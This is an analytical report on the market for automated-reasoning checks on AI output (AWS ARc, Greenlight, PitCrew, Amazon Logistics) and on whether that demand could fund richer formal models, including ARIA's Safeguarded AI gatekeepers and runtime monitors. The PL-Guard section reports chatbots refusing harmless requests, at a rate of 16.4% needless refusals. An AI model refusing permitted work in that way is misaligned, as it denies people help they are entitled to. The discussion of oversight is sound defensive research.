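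Finding bugs requires less of a formal model than proving that there are none. If the model is incomplete, C2 may miss bugs, but those it finds can still be real. Developers can often confirm a bug by running the code with messages in the order that triggers it.

### Could an HR policy or a hospital ward qualify?

In AWS's most successful cases, people built the system being modelled and gave it exact semantics, so a definite rule determines what it does in each situation. One owner controls the system, a failure is expensive, and the model can be used many times. A human-resources policy and a hospital ward each meet some of these conditions.

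An HR policy is made by people, but its meaning is not exact. An engineer can test what an access policy does by sending a request and seeing whether it succeeds, but an employee who is unsure whether "12 months of service" includes unpaid leave has to ask a manager, and another manager might answer differently. The company can settle this by choosing one meaning, which makes ARc possible. A hospital ward has some exact parts, such as the staff rota and the software in its infusion pumps. A solver could check that the rota always includes a nurse trained in resuscitation. But no one can look up the rule that determines how a frail patient will respond to a new drug, so a model of the patient would have to rely on medical evidence and allow for uncertainty.

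Control matters because it lets the owner change the system to suit the model. AWS could correct its documentation, choose a threshold for "public" and design a hypervisor component that was easier to verify. An employer can rewrite an unclear leave policy, within employment law and any union agreement. A hospital has much less control. It buys its pumps and records software from other companies, regulators restrict what it can change, and patients may refuse treatment or forget to mention a medicine they take at home.

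Mistakes are most serious on the hospital ward, where a wrong dose can kill someone. A wrong answer about parental leave may lose an employee several weeks' pay, which is serious for them, but the company can usually afford to correct it. High stakes alone don't lead to formal models, since cloud companies had them before hospitals did.

The greatest advantage of access policies is that a model of them can be reused. All AWS customers write them in the same language, so a single model serves everyone, and by 2025 Zelkova had been in production for more than seven years. An employer whose 10,000 staff each ask two questions about leave a year would need only 20,000 checks a year, and its policy model would be of little use to another employer. But a model of a country's parental-leave law could serve every employer there. Similarly, hospital wards differ in their layout, staffing and patients,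 but many use the same infusion pump, so a model of the pump would have far more users than a model of any one ward.

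## Who buys these checks and who else sells them

Most of the customers AWS has named want help with work that specialists already do by comparing documents with written rules, such as design reviews, securities filings and mortgage audits. None of the named customers is paying for a model of a hospital ward. Nearly all the evidence about them comes from AWS, its partners, or customers speaking in the sellers' publicity.

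| Organisation | What it wants to check | Stage | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Air Lines | Whether agents follow airline policies (Greenlight) | Plan | None yet |
| LoanLogics, which sells mortgage-audit technology | Whether agents follow lenders' policies (Greenlight) | Plan | None yet |
| Lucid Motors, a maker of electric cars | Financial forecasts (ARc) | Between prototype and regular use | Forecasts in under a minute instead of weeks |
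| First Education & Technology Group | A chatbot's answers to students (ARc) | In use | Up to 80% less work to set up rules |
| Amazon Logistics | Proposals for vehicle chargers (ARc) | In use | "Minutes" instead of about 8 hours |
| PitCrew, which builds AI agents for financial firms | Regulatory forms and marketing (ARc) | Three agents in production | 30 minutes instead of two weeks |

All four results measure time or effort, and none is an error rate.

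AWS's April 2026 article, which HKU SPACE republished, also mentions insurers, utilities and drug-marketing projects but does not name the companies. Some of these uses come from PwC, a consultancy that describes itself as a launch partner for automated reasoning. In 2024, PwC announced that it would add the checks to its software for medical and legal review and to its call-centre products. A 2025 article by the two companies, *PwC and AWS Build Responsible AI with Automated Reasoning on Amazon Bedrock*, describes three uses that PwC's teams developed, including one that helps financial firms classify their AI systems under the European Union's AI Act. These announcements show that PwC expects to find buyers, which is weaker evidence of demand than a paying client would be.

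### Chargers at Amazon's delivery stations

Amazon Logistics is installing electric vehicle charging points at its delivery stations. Each installation proposal has to comply with regional regulations and Amazon's own technical specifications. According to AWS, an engineer used to spend about eight hours on each proposal, comparing cable sizes, protection ratings, load calculations and dozens of other values with the requirements. The proposals follow no common template, so the engineer also had to search each one for the values.

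The team and AWS built a review portal. Claude divides the specifications into subjects, such as cable protection, load balancing and earthing, and ARc's software turns each subject into a policy model. When a proposal arrives, Claude reads it, works out the value of each variable and points to the supporting evidence. The solver compares these values with the rules and explains any violation. An engineer makes the final decision, and can correct a value and rerun the check without restarting the review.

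AWS has not published the rules, but a common electrical requirement shows what one might look like. A circuit breaker must let through the current that the charger needs, but no more than the cable can safely carry:

`(= isCableProtected (and (<= chargerCurrent breakerRating) (<= breakerRating cableCapacity)))`

Suppose a proposal combines a 32-amp charger, a 40-amp breaker and a cable that can carry 36 amps. The cable could overheat before the breaker cut the power, so the check would return Invalid for the claim that the cable is protected. Because the rule uses an equals sign instead of an arrow, the check would also return Valid for the same claim about a proposal that meets both conditions.

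This suits ARc much better than a conversation about a refund, because most of the requirements are numerical limits and the engineers who review the results are responsible for the internal standards. AWS promises "no probabilistic uncertainty", but that is true only of the solver. Claude reads the proposal first, and if it misread 36 amps as 46, the solver would approve the dangerous cable.

The case study does not give an exact time for the new reviews, the number of proposals the team has checked, or how often the portal's verdicts matched an engineer's. The team could easily measure the match rate by running old proposals through the portal, since engineers have already reviewed them by hand.

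If "dozens of sites" means 50, the old method would take 400 hours, so the portal could save at most about ten weeks of one engineer's time here. That may not cover the cost of building custom software, which is why reuse matters. The team designed the portal for reuse and is looking for other engineering reviews to put through it. Amazon Logistics belongs to the same company as AWS, so its choice is weaker evidence of demand than an outside customer's would be.

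### Two customers outside Amazon

PitCrew is the clearest case of an outside company using ARc in production. AWS reports that PitCrew has turned regulations and business standards into 40 policy models, which three of its agents use in different combinations. One agent reviews drafts of Form ADV, which investment advisers file to register with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It breaks the draft into claims, has ARc check them against the form's rules and instructions, and then marks the form as ready to file or suggests corrections.

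PitCrew's customers reportedly save two weeks that they used to spend cross-referencing documents and rules, which is what ARc does. Other savings in the case study have less to do with logic. Opening a client account takes 10 minutes instead of three to four hours, but staff spent those hours retyping data from one system into another. Marketing posts clear in 30 seconds instead of three days, but they spent most of those three days waiting for a reviewer, and a language-model judge could also have shortened that wait.

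It is even harder to tell what ARc contributed at Lucid. AWS says the company used the checks to make sure forecasts obeyed predefined financial rules, but the speed-up came from new forecasting tools. PwC's *Faster forecasts to fuel a data-driven future* includes a testimonial crediting PwC's team with building those tools from Lucid's operational data. A solver could confirm that regional sales add up to the company's total or that a forecast stays within a spending limit, but not that customers will buy the cars.

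Accounts also differ on how far along the project is. AWS writes that Lucid "scaled" 14 uses of AI in ten weeks, while ZenML, a software vendor that collects such case studies, calls them proofs of concept. The trade publication CIO reports that Lucid "rapidly prototyped" its forecasting and reporting tools and that the 14 uses are now spreading through the business. None of these accounts shows how many of the 14 use ARc.

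### What the buyers want

Amazon Logistics and PitCrew value the checks mainly because specialists spend less time on routine comparisons. The customer stories contain little evidence that the checks also reduce wrong answers, which would be another good reason to buy them. The closest evidence comes from AWS's Byron Cook, who told VentureBeat in 2025 that some preview customers let AWS examine their data. Cook said ARc performed about as well as people with a copy of the rule book, but he gave no figures.

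LoanLogics plans to use Greenlight to check that its agents follow the thousands of policies lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks, and to document why the agents made each decision. "In mortgage lending, knowing a loan passed isn't enough," Terrell Cassada, a LoanLogics executive, said in Pogorelec's article. A list of the rules behind a decision is useful to an auditor even if the verdict is wrong, because it shows where to look for the mistake.

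A regulator may not accept the proof in place of a person's judgement. *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that the SAFE Act, the US law on licensing loan officers, does not require a licence for an AI loan officer. Other laws and the regulators still call for a person to be responsible. LoanLogics's audit trail could help that person, but they would remain answerable for the loan.

AWS makes a stronger claim in its article on First Education & Technology Group, whose ten rules cover data protection and student safety. It says that education regulators require "mathematically provable compliance evidence" under the Safer Technologies 4 Schools framework. The article does not name a regulator that has examined such a proof, and neither do the PitCrew and Amazon Logistics case studies.

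With Greenlight, AWS is mainly selling customers the confidence to let agents act alone. AWS's Matt Garman said at the launch that customers often say a lack of trust keeps them from putting agents into production. To him, trust means being able to "confidently sign-off" on complex work that an agent does by itself, Mzekandaba reports. According to Wheatley, some users feel that having a person approve each important decision defeats the purpose of automation.

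Permission could be worth far more than the time saved on reviews. Millward describes a Morgan Stanley report which found that security and trust limit companies' AI spending more than doubts about the return on investment. The bank estimates that large American companies spend $34–46 billion a year on usage-based access to AI models, and expects this to grow by about 30%, or $10–14 billion, over the next 12 months. These estimates cover spending on AI models, so they don't show how much anyone would pay for Greenlight. But they suggest why AWS might sell checks at $0.17 per 1,000 text units. If the checks persuade customers to run more agents, AWS can earn much more from the computing those agents use.

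It is unclear how many customers have been persuaded so far. AWS's case studies and its April 2026 article don't give revenue, the number of paying customers or the number of checks. PitCrew's 40 policies and three agents are the most specific figures for production use. Greenlight's early users include Accenture, PwC and Presidio, which help other companies install AWS's products. Presidio's Sharan Gurunathan told Millward that his company had been "experimenting" with some of the services.

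### Does it save money?

Buliani and colleagues compare $80,000 for human review with $13.60 for automated checks. They assume a company whose staff read all 100,000 of its monthly conversations, which would take 2,000 hours a month, or about twelve full-time reviewers. But they wrote the article for start-ups, and they say that a company of five people cannot afford a quality-assurance team. Few of their readers can be spending the $80,000 that the checks are supposed to save.

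The comparison also leaves out the work of vetting the policy model. Buliani and colleagues tell start-ups that they are only "activating something you already have", because the policy documents exist. But when AWS introduced a tool to automate part of refining a policy, it described the process as "a manual cycle of diagnose, hand-edit, retest, and repeat". At the Greenlight launch, Garman told AWS's partners that customers would "really need your help" with the new tools. The work also continues once a tool is in use. AWS's design for a hospital compliance tool includes a program that regularly searches government websites for changes in the regulations.

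A break-even calculation can include these costs. Suppose a company does have people read every answer, and its chatbot is wrong 5% of the time. Suppose also that:

- A review costs 80 cents, as Buliani and colleagues estimate, and catches every mistake.
- Answers that ARc marks Valid skip the review, and people read the rest.
- ARc performs as it did on An and colleagues' benchmark. Out of 10,000 answers it then approves 1,429, of which 9 are wrong.
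- Building and vetting the policy model takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, or $4,000, and later maintenance costs nothing.

Skipping 1,429 reviews saves $1,143, and the checks cost $1.36. If each wrong approval costs the company *L* dollars, then

saving per 10,000 answers = 1,143 − 1.36 − 9 × *L*

| Cost of one wrong approval | Saving per 10,000 answers | Answers needed to repay $4,000 |
|---|---|---|
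| $10 | $1,052 | 38,000 |
| $50 | $692 | 58,000 |
| $100 | $242 | 165,000 |
| $150 | −$208 | Never |

At 100,000 conversations a month, the company would recover its $4,000 in under two weeks if a wrong approval cost $10, and in about seven weeks if it cost $100. If a wrong approval cost more than $127, the company would lose money on every batch, however little the vetting cost. This is awkward for AWS, which markets the checks to industries where mistakes are expensive.

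Careful vetting should improve these results. If the company's model matched the corrected Ryanair model's 45.5% recall, the company would save about $3,460 per 10,000 answers and recover its $4,000 after fewer than 12,000 answers, provided wrong approvals remained negligible.

A start-up that reviews no answers today has no spending on reviewers to save, so the checks would help it only by catching mistakes. If staff read a random sample of the chatbot's answers, one in 20 would be wrong, and finding each mistake would cost $16. If they read only the answers that ARc had not approved, about one in 17 would be wrong, and finding each mistake would cost about $14. The difference is small because ARc also does not approve many correct answers. Reading only the answers marked Invalid might work much better, but the benchmark results do not show whether it would.

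Buliani and colleagues point out that violations of HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, can cost up to $2,067,813 a year for a single category of violation. A company facing such a fine would gladly pay for a check that prevented it. But the size of the fine does not show how much ARc would reduce the risk, because an answer can match the clinical policy and still reveal one patient's records to another.

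### Other sellers

Other companies sold combinations of language models and logic before AWS did. When ARc became generally available, VentureBeat wrote that few companies offered "neurosymbolic" products, which combine neural networks with explicit rules or logic, and named Kognitos, Franz Inc. and UMNAI. A product with that label need not prove anything. The term would also cover a program in which a language model reads an invoice and ordinary code compares the total with a spending limit.

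Buyers need to know whether a product proves something about their rules or only enforces them. ARc proves that an answer follows from a policy model but leaves enforcement to the customer. The AgentCore gateway enforces rules on tool calls, Cedar Analysis can prove facts about those rules beforehand, and Greenlight does both.

Imandra, which began with software for financial markets, sells a theorem prover, so its customers can prove that a property holds in every case their model covers. Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit checks agents' actions against policies while the agents run. This kind of enforcement can be very useful without any proof. A check that reliably blocks refunds above $500 protects a shop from an $800 refund, even if nobody has worked out whether an agent could pay two refunds of $400.

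Kognitos seems to see some benefit in AWS's entry into the market. It reposted an article on its press page that is mostly about Amazon and calls automated reasoning an essential part of Amazon's strategy for agents. In it, Garman describes ARc as "game-changing". A small vendor can use that attention to explain its own product, even though AWS is a much larger competitor.

Other companies are building on AWS's tools instead of competing with them. According to Pogorelec, Datadog, ServiceNow, Accenture and Salesforce are adding Greenlight to their own products and services or plan to do so. Millward reports that the market researcher IDC expects consultancies to have an opportunity to write "rule packs", ready-made rules for particular regulated industries. A bank that bought one would still have to compare it with its own procedures, but it could start from rules that other banks had already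 tested.

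## Whether this demand could pay for richer models of a domain

A rule pack for banks would still describe documents, like the policy models that AWS's named customers use today. A shop's refund rule is true because the shop sets it. If the shop shortens the period from 30 days to 14, someone has to update the formula, but nobody has to investigate whether 14 is correct. But evidence can show that a statement about fire, disease or human behaviour is false, no matter who approved it.

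Suppose a company's specification for car chargers requires at least one metre between a charger and a wooden wall:

`(= isClearanceCompliant (>= clearanceMetres 1))`

If the plans show exactly one metre, a solver can prove that the installation complies. Amazon Logistics checks its charger proposals against numerical limits much like this one. But the company presumably wrote the rule to stop a burning charger from setting fire to the wall, and whether one metre is enough for that depends on the fire. A simple formula from fire engineering treats the fire as a point that radiates heat equally in all directions:

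*q* = *χQ* / (4π*r*²)

Here *Q* is the power of the fire, *χ* is the share it gives off as radiation, *r* is the distance to the wall, and *q* is the heat that reaches each square metre. Suppose *χ* is 0.3 and the wood ignites at 12.5 kilowatts per square metre. A 500-kilowatt fire one metre away would deliver 11.9, too little to ignite the wall. A 600-kilowatt fire would deliver 14.3 and ignite it, even though the installation complies with the rule in both cases.

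A solver could use the formula to prove that no fire below 523 kilowatts ignites the wall, though the formula is unreliable close to a large flame. The solver could not establish how powerful charger fires get. Someone would have to burn some chargers or study past fires to find that out. The company can adopt one metre as its rule, but whether that distance is safe depends on how chargers burn.

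The policy model contains the one-metre requirement but not the reason for it. This does no harm while every site has room for the full metre. If a site has only 80 centimetres, the company may want to know whether a steel screen would make up the difference, and it can't work that out from the policy model. Requests for exceptions are one reason a buyer of rule checks might want a model of the fire.

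### Between a refund rule and a hospital ward

There are several kinds of model between a refund rule and a hospital ward:

| What the model covers | Logic it needs | Who could check it | Who might pay | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One case against fixed rules | True-or-false variables and arithmetic | The policy's owner | Companies with chatbots or documents to review | ARc |
| Sequences of events | Temporal logic | The owner of the process, using logs | Companies that run agents | Dogwood, and Greenlight in preview |
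| A whole organisation's data | Quantifiers over people, teams and accounts | The staff who keep the records | Large employers, banks and hospitals | Amazon's internal model of its access policies |
| Public law | Rules with ranked exceptions | Officials, lawyers and courts | Governments, and companies that apply the same law | Catala |
| Physical systems | Differential equations combined with on-off switches | Engineers with measurements | Equipment makers, grid operators and insurers | Research tools and proofs about limited systems |
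| People's responses | Probabilities and comparisons with what would otherwise have happened | Researchers with trials or long records | Governments and research funders | Mostly statistical models without proofs |

An organisation's data is where facts about the world begin to matter. Take the rule that no more than two people in any team may be on leave in the same week. For every team *t* and week *w*, it requires

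∀*t* ∀*w*: |{*p* ∈ *t* : onLeave(*p*, *w*)}| ≤ 2

With 500 teams and 52 weeks, this takes 26,000 counts, which an ordinary database can do. A solver becomes useful for questions about leave that nobody has booked yet. For example, if two managers can each approve leave for the same team, a solver could find a sequence of approvals that puts three people on leave at once. But the company cannot make every record in the database true by declaring it. The records may show someone on leave who came to work.

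### Public law

Lawmakers decide what a law says, just as a company decides its refund policy, but the same law applies to everyone, so one formal model of a tax could serve a whole country. Exceptions are a large part of what makes law hard to formalize. ARc applies all its rules at once, which is why two fair translations of Ryanair's policy contradicted each other.

Catala, a programming language for legislation, avoids this with prioritised default logic. *Catala* (2021) describes it as the first programming language designed with this logic at its core. In simplified notation, a rule looks like this:

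⟨ exceptions | condition ⊢ result ⟩

The program tries the exceptions first. If one applies, its result replaces the general one. If none applies and the condition holds, the general result stands. If two exceptions of equal rank apply, the program reports a conflict. Ryanair's rules would become

⟨ deniedBoarding ⊢ refund | flightOperated ∧ ¬travelled ⊢ noRefund ⟩

A passenger the airline had denied boarding would get the refund, and nobody would have to rewrite the general rule for each new exception. Catala is meant for calculation, though, so it needs a value for every input. If a passenger does not mention why they missed the flight, ARc can return Satisfiable, but a Catala program would need the reason before it could decide.

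Catala's designers used the language to express complex sections of the US Internal Revenue Code and the rules for French family benefits. They also proved that their method of converting Catala into simpler code is correct. The proof does not cover the translation of the statute into Catala, so a lawyer still has to compare the two.

The French tax code is a much larger test. It runs to about 3,500 pages, according to *Programming Languages and Law* (2022), and the tax authority, the DGFiP, has to use it to calculate what each taxpayer owes. Its program relied on M, a language the authority had designed in 1990 for its own use. Researchers worked out an exact definition of what M programs mean. They then built a successor, M++, and a compiler for both languages, aiming eventually to prove that the program calculates the tax correctly.

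The DGFiP also has a Catala code repository for income tax. One of its labels marks legal interpretations that the authority has validated, and another marks items for the next joint coding session. The tax authority can therefore decide how an unclear passage should be coded, which an outside vendor could not do with the same standing. The labels show that work is in progress, but not that Catala calculates anyone's actual tax bill.

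France has to calculate everyone's tax, so it has a reason to pay for such a model that has little to do with proofs. Payroll firms and other companies that already need a working program for a set of rules are in a similar position. They could not just upload the tax code to ARc. If the tax code yielded as many rules per page as Amazon's 274-page test document, its 3,500 pages would produce about 18,700 rules, 37 times the public service's quota.

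### Physical systems

A model of a physical system has to describe change over time. Engineers call a system hybrid if it combines continuous change, such as a rising temperature, with discrete events, such as a controller cutting the power. Suppose a charger's plug warms up while current flows and otherwise cools towards the surrounding air, which is at 20 °C. If *T* is the plug's temperature and time is in minutes, then

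power on: d*T*/d*t* = 4 − 0.05(*T* − 20)

power off: d*T*/d*t* = −0.05(*T* − 20)

If the power stayed on, the plug would approach 100 °C. A controller measures the temperature once a minute and switches the power off for the next minute if the plug has reached 70 °C. The plug starts cool and must never exceed 75 °C.

One way to prove this is to find a boundary that the temperature cannot cross. Let *c* be the time since the last measurement, from 0 to 1 minute. Whenever the power is on,

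*T* ≤ 70 + 1.5*c*

- Just after a measurement, *c* is 0. The power is on only if the plug is below 70 °C, so the inequality holds.
- Between measurements, the boundary rises by 1.5 degrees a minute. A plug that reached it would be at 70 °C or more, so it would be warming by at most 4 − 0.05 × 50 = 1.5 degrees a minute, which is not fast enough to cross.
- When the power is off, a hot plug only cools.

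The plug therefore never gets hotter than 71.5 °C. Checking the proposed boundary takes only arithmetic. Finding one can be much harder, and no procedure can settle such questions for every hybrid system.

The proof applies only to a plug that obeys the equations. A corroded contact might produce heat three times as fast, which would change the 4 in the first equation to 12. The plug could then go from just under 70 °C to about 79 °C between two measurements. An engineer can allow for some of this by proving the result for a range of values. The same argument, with 70 + 5*c* as the boundary, proves that the plug stays at or below 75 °C for any heating term up to 7.5. The guarantee then depends on the heating term of a real plug never exceeding 7.5 degrees a minute, which the engineer can test.

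In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann describes how a British research programme hopes to extend such proofs to much larger systems. The boundary for the plug is an example of what Ammann calls a certificate, a compact object that is much easier to check than to find. If a neural network controls a power grid, it may be impossible to write a certificate by hand, but researchers can train a second network to act as one and check it with a small trusted program. Ammann also proposes monitors that compare incoming measurements with the model while the system runs. A monitor on the charger could detect that the plug was warming too fast and switch to a backup controller.

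Ammann's best evidence from real machines concerns software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proofs covered the onboard code, which has exact semantics, but not the airflow over the rotor.

### People's responses

On a hospital ward, the outcome also depends on what people do. Suppose an infusion pump develops a dangerous fault on one day in 1,000, and a nurse misses the alarm between 1% and 20% of the time. The daily risk that a fault goes unnoticed is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 5,000. A proof could use the higher figure as a limit, but its result would hold on the real ward only if the range for missed alarms were right. Using the model could also change that range, because nurses who know that software is checking the pumps may pay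 less attention to them.

Ammann wants specifications that can limit the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the AI system had done nothing. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so this comparison has to come from trials or causal assumptions. Ammann acknowledges that for subjects such as epidemiology and macroeconomics, the aim may have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. A proof of consistency would be useful to scientists who combine several models, but less useful to a hospital deciding whether to let an agent adjust doses, because a consistent model can still predict the wrong effect.

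### Guaranteed safe AI and the British programme

In 2024, researchers gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to a family of approaches that would bring these kinds of model together. They have three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification. If *W* is the world model, *A* the AI system and *ε* the largest acceptable risk, the verifier might have to prove that

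P(harm | *W*, *A*) ≤ *ε*

The probability is the one that follows from *W*, so if *W* leaves out the nurse, the proof does too.

Ammann's programme, Safeguarded AI, is the main publicly funded attempt to put the idea into practice. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started it in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million. The original plan was to show that AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act on the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees.

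The plan has since changed a great deal. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the project and moved the £18 million to software tools. David Dalrymple, who ran the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he expected general AI models to gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned call for applications that involve physical systems, though existing projects could run to their scheduled end. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. As of early December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects, all about cybersecurity and worth £22 million in total.

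Dalrymple said ARIA gave up on physical models because AI was advancing faster than he had expected and because feedback comes much faster in information technology. The change was not a response to any failure of the models. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for connections to power grids and water systems. The firewall would protect a grid from intruders without requiring a model of the electricity. Still, ARIA chose to begin with software even though it does not need paying customers. A company that has to show a return within a few years has more reason to do the same.

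Some of the work on richer models continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists active research on certificates for systems with random behaviour and on Petri nets, diagrams that can represent how materials or messages move through a process. With ARIA funding, a start-up called HASH has built mathematical models of pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in the industry. No single document describes how a drug gets from a factory to a patient, so the team could not simply upload one, as an employer can with its leave policy.

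The programme ends in late 2027, and someone else will then have to pay for further work. Ammann expects its most important applications to come from others after it ends. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for cybersecurity proposals accordingly asks for teams that can carry their work towards large-scale use, for example through spin-out companies.

### Where the money could come from

Fees for checking answers would raise little money for richer models. At $0.17 per 1,000 text units, AWS would have to check about 5.9 billion units to take in $1 million. A customer that checked a million short exchanges a day would take 16 years to pay that much, and AWS would also have to cover the cost of running the checks.

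Agents that act alone are a more promising source of funding. Morgan Stanley estimated that large American companies spend $34–46 billion a year on access to AI models. An extra 1% of that, spent on making agents trustworthy, would come to $340–460 million a year. The need for richer formal models could also grow as agents do more. An agent that reviews charger proposals needs only the specification, but one that decides when each van charges has to predict the load on the site's cables.

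Formal models are also getting cheaper to write. Weng, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *Autoformalization in the Era of Large Language Models* that formally proving the four-colour theorem took nearly five years, and the Kepler conjecture more than a decade. They hope that automatic translation into formal language will spread from mathematics to software engineering, security auditing and scientific computing. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program by itself, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

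The savings are smaller for models of the physical world, because experiments such as burning a charger cost as much as before. Suppose writing formulas and proofs accounts for 70% of the cost of a fire model and experiments account for the other 30%. If AI made the writing 100 times cheaper, the whole model would still cost about 31% as much as before. Ammann expects people to focus on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and these are the hardest parts to automate safely.

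Sharing a model could lower each buyer's cost further. If a vetted model of a mortgage rulebook cost $400,000, 100 lenders sharing it would each pay $4,000. Lending is a plausible place for this to start because LoanLogics's customers receive policies from government agencies and investors, and many lenders have to follow the same ones. AWS also suggests using ARc for insurance eligibility and for zoning laws, which are shared by every builder in a town.

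Insurers might even pay for models of the physical world, rather than of written specifications. An insurer that covers thousands of charger sites loses money when a wall burns, even if the installation met the specification. It also has records of past fires, which the owner of a single site does not. Insurers show no sign yet of buying such models from companies like AWS, but they have a clearer reason to do so than most of ARc's customers.

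### Why buyers may stop at rules

Customers often need only compliance. An engineer who has to sign off a charger wants to know whether it meets the specification, and a lender wants to show an auditor that it followed the investor's policy. If the specification or policy is wrong, that is usually a problem for whoever wrote it.

A rule with a wide safety margin can also replace a model. If the company doubled the clearance to two metres, a 600-kilowatt fire would deliver only 3.6 kilowatts per square metre to the wall, well below the 12.5 that would ignite it. The company would not need to know the fire's exact power. A model is worth paying for only when the extra space costs more than the research, as it might in a crowded city depot.

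The models that companies do pay for may never be combined into a larger one. PitCrew has 40 policy models but no obvious reason to give them to its competitors. A shared model would also raise the question of who pays when it is wrong. Ammann points out that a regulator or another company will act on a proof only if they have good reason to believe that it concerns the system they are dealing with. She says that how to check a proof without seeing the confidential information behind it still needs research.

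ARc's design favours small models. AWS advises keeping each policy to one subject, which is sensible for a chatbot, but a model of a hospital ward is valuable because it connects subjects. A shortage of trained nurses matters more on a day when several patients need a drug that only those nurses can give, and separate models of staffing and medication would not represent that connection.

The solver's limits are another obstacle. The fire formula divides by the square of the distance, and the plug's temperature follows an exponential curve, so ARc might return TooComplex for either. Other solvers and certificates can handle some of these problems, but a customer would have to buy a different product and hire people who know how to use it.

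On this evidence, demand for rule checks seems likely to pay for models of event sequences, company records and widely shared regulations. The contents of these models are mostly stipulated, and agents make the models more useful. Physical models will probably depend on buyers who lose money when the model is wrong, such as device makers and insurers. Demand seems least likely to pay for models of how people respond, because they are the hardest to check and existing customers have shown little interest in them.

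### Building the model during the check

A company may not need a large standing model if software can build a small one for each question. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, describe such a system, which they developed at Amazon and the University of Pennsylvania. It checks the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer, one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into logic using the vocabulary it already has. If a term is missing, it adds one and tries again, up to three times.
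2. A solver checks whether the step contradicts what the system has established so far, or follows from it.
3. If neither is the case, a language model looks for premises that would support the step. They can come from the question, a source document or common sense.
4. The solver discards premises that contradict the earlier ones and checks whether the rest prove the step. A second language model can also judge whether the premises are acceptable.

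In one example, Charlie's birth year is 2005, and the reasoning states that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. The system has no term for age, so it adds one. It then supplies a premise from common sense:

∀*x*, *y*: age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birthYear(*x*)

This proves the step. Feng and colleagues write that if the reasoning had stated "at most 15", the premise would contradict it. The premise as written would not, because an age of 14 satisfies both. To find a contradiction, the system would also need a premise that someone's age is at least the current year minus their birth year minus one. People take this for granted, so it is easy to leave out.

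The researchers tested the system on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and questions about tax law (SARA), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. The last column below follows from their other percentages:

| Test | Reasoning that passed | Answers correct when it passed | Answers correct when it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
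| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

Feng and colleagues call a pass a strong predictor of a correct answer, which is fair for the puzzles, whose rules are all in the text, but much less true of the biomedical questions, where answers were almost as accurate when the reasoning failed. Adding premises let the system approve far more reasoning. When the researchers switched that step off, only 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6% of the reasoning passed.

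They also let the language model revise reasoning that had failed the check. Pass rates rose to 60.1%, 33.4% and 25.2%, but the accuracy of the answers fell by 1.7 points on the puzzles and rose by only 0.6 and 1.4 points on the other two tests. In ARc's rewriting experiments, too, more text passed the check without the answers becoming much more reliable.

This approach removes the need to write a model in advance, but nobody reviews the premises before the system uses them. On the tax questions, the judge accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises. If an argument needed three of them and their faults were unrelated, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot guarantee its premises are true. If asked about a charger, the system might supply the premise that a wall one metre from a fire does not ignite, and a judge might accept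 it.

A company could still slowly build a domain model from the premises if reviewers kept those they had confirmed. The model would start with the facts that people's questions depend on most. Feng and colleagues did not test this.

### Attaching probabilities to facts

Another alternative is to keep the model small and represent what is uncertain as a probability. The logic-based guardrail in *PL-Guard* works this way. A language model answers "True" or "False" to a question about each relevant fact, such as whether the request is harmful. The system takes the probabilities *q*ₜ and *q*ᶠ that the model assigns to the two words and calculates

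*p* = *q*ₜ / (*q*ₜ + *q*ᶠ)

A program called ProbLog then works out the probability that each rule applies. In one test, a user asked how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refused. The system assigned a probability of 0.867 to the refusal and 0.621 to the request being harmless. Multiplying them gives a probability of about 0.54 that the rule against refusing harmless requests applies. This is above the 0.5 threshold, so the system instructed the chatbot to answer.

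Multiplying the two scores assumes that the facts are independent. If they are not, the probability that both are true could be anywhere from 0.488 to 0.621, so the right decision could be on either side of the threshold. The scores are also uncalibrated, so facts scored 0.867 may not be true 86.7% of the time.

In another example, the rules were applied to wrong facts. A user asked how to get another person's official record, which the benchmark counts as an unsafe request. The language model put the probability that the request was harmful at only 6%, so the rules did not flag it and the chatbot directed the user to the relevant government office. *PL-Guard* suggests adding facts about other people's records and the user's authorisation, although it notes that the chatbot's answer was arguably safe.

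The researchers tested how much such additions help. When they went from 4 facts to 16, unsafe answers fell from 2.0% to 0.5% (three fewer out of 200) and needless refusals fell from 16.4% to 14.4% (five fewer out of 250). Going to 24 made no further difference. The improvements are small enough that they could be due to chance, and they give a buyer little reason to pay for a much more detailed model of this particular problem.

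A probability would suit the charger case well, because the wall burns only if the fire releases more than about 524 kilowatts, and no one can know in advance whether it will. But an insurer would need that probability to come from fire tests or claims records, not from how likely a language model is to answer "True".
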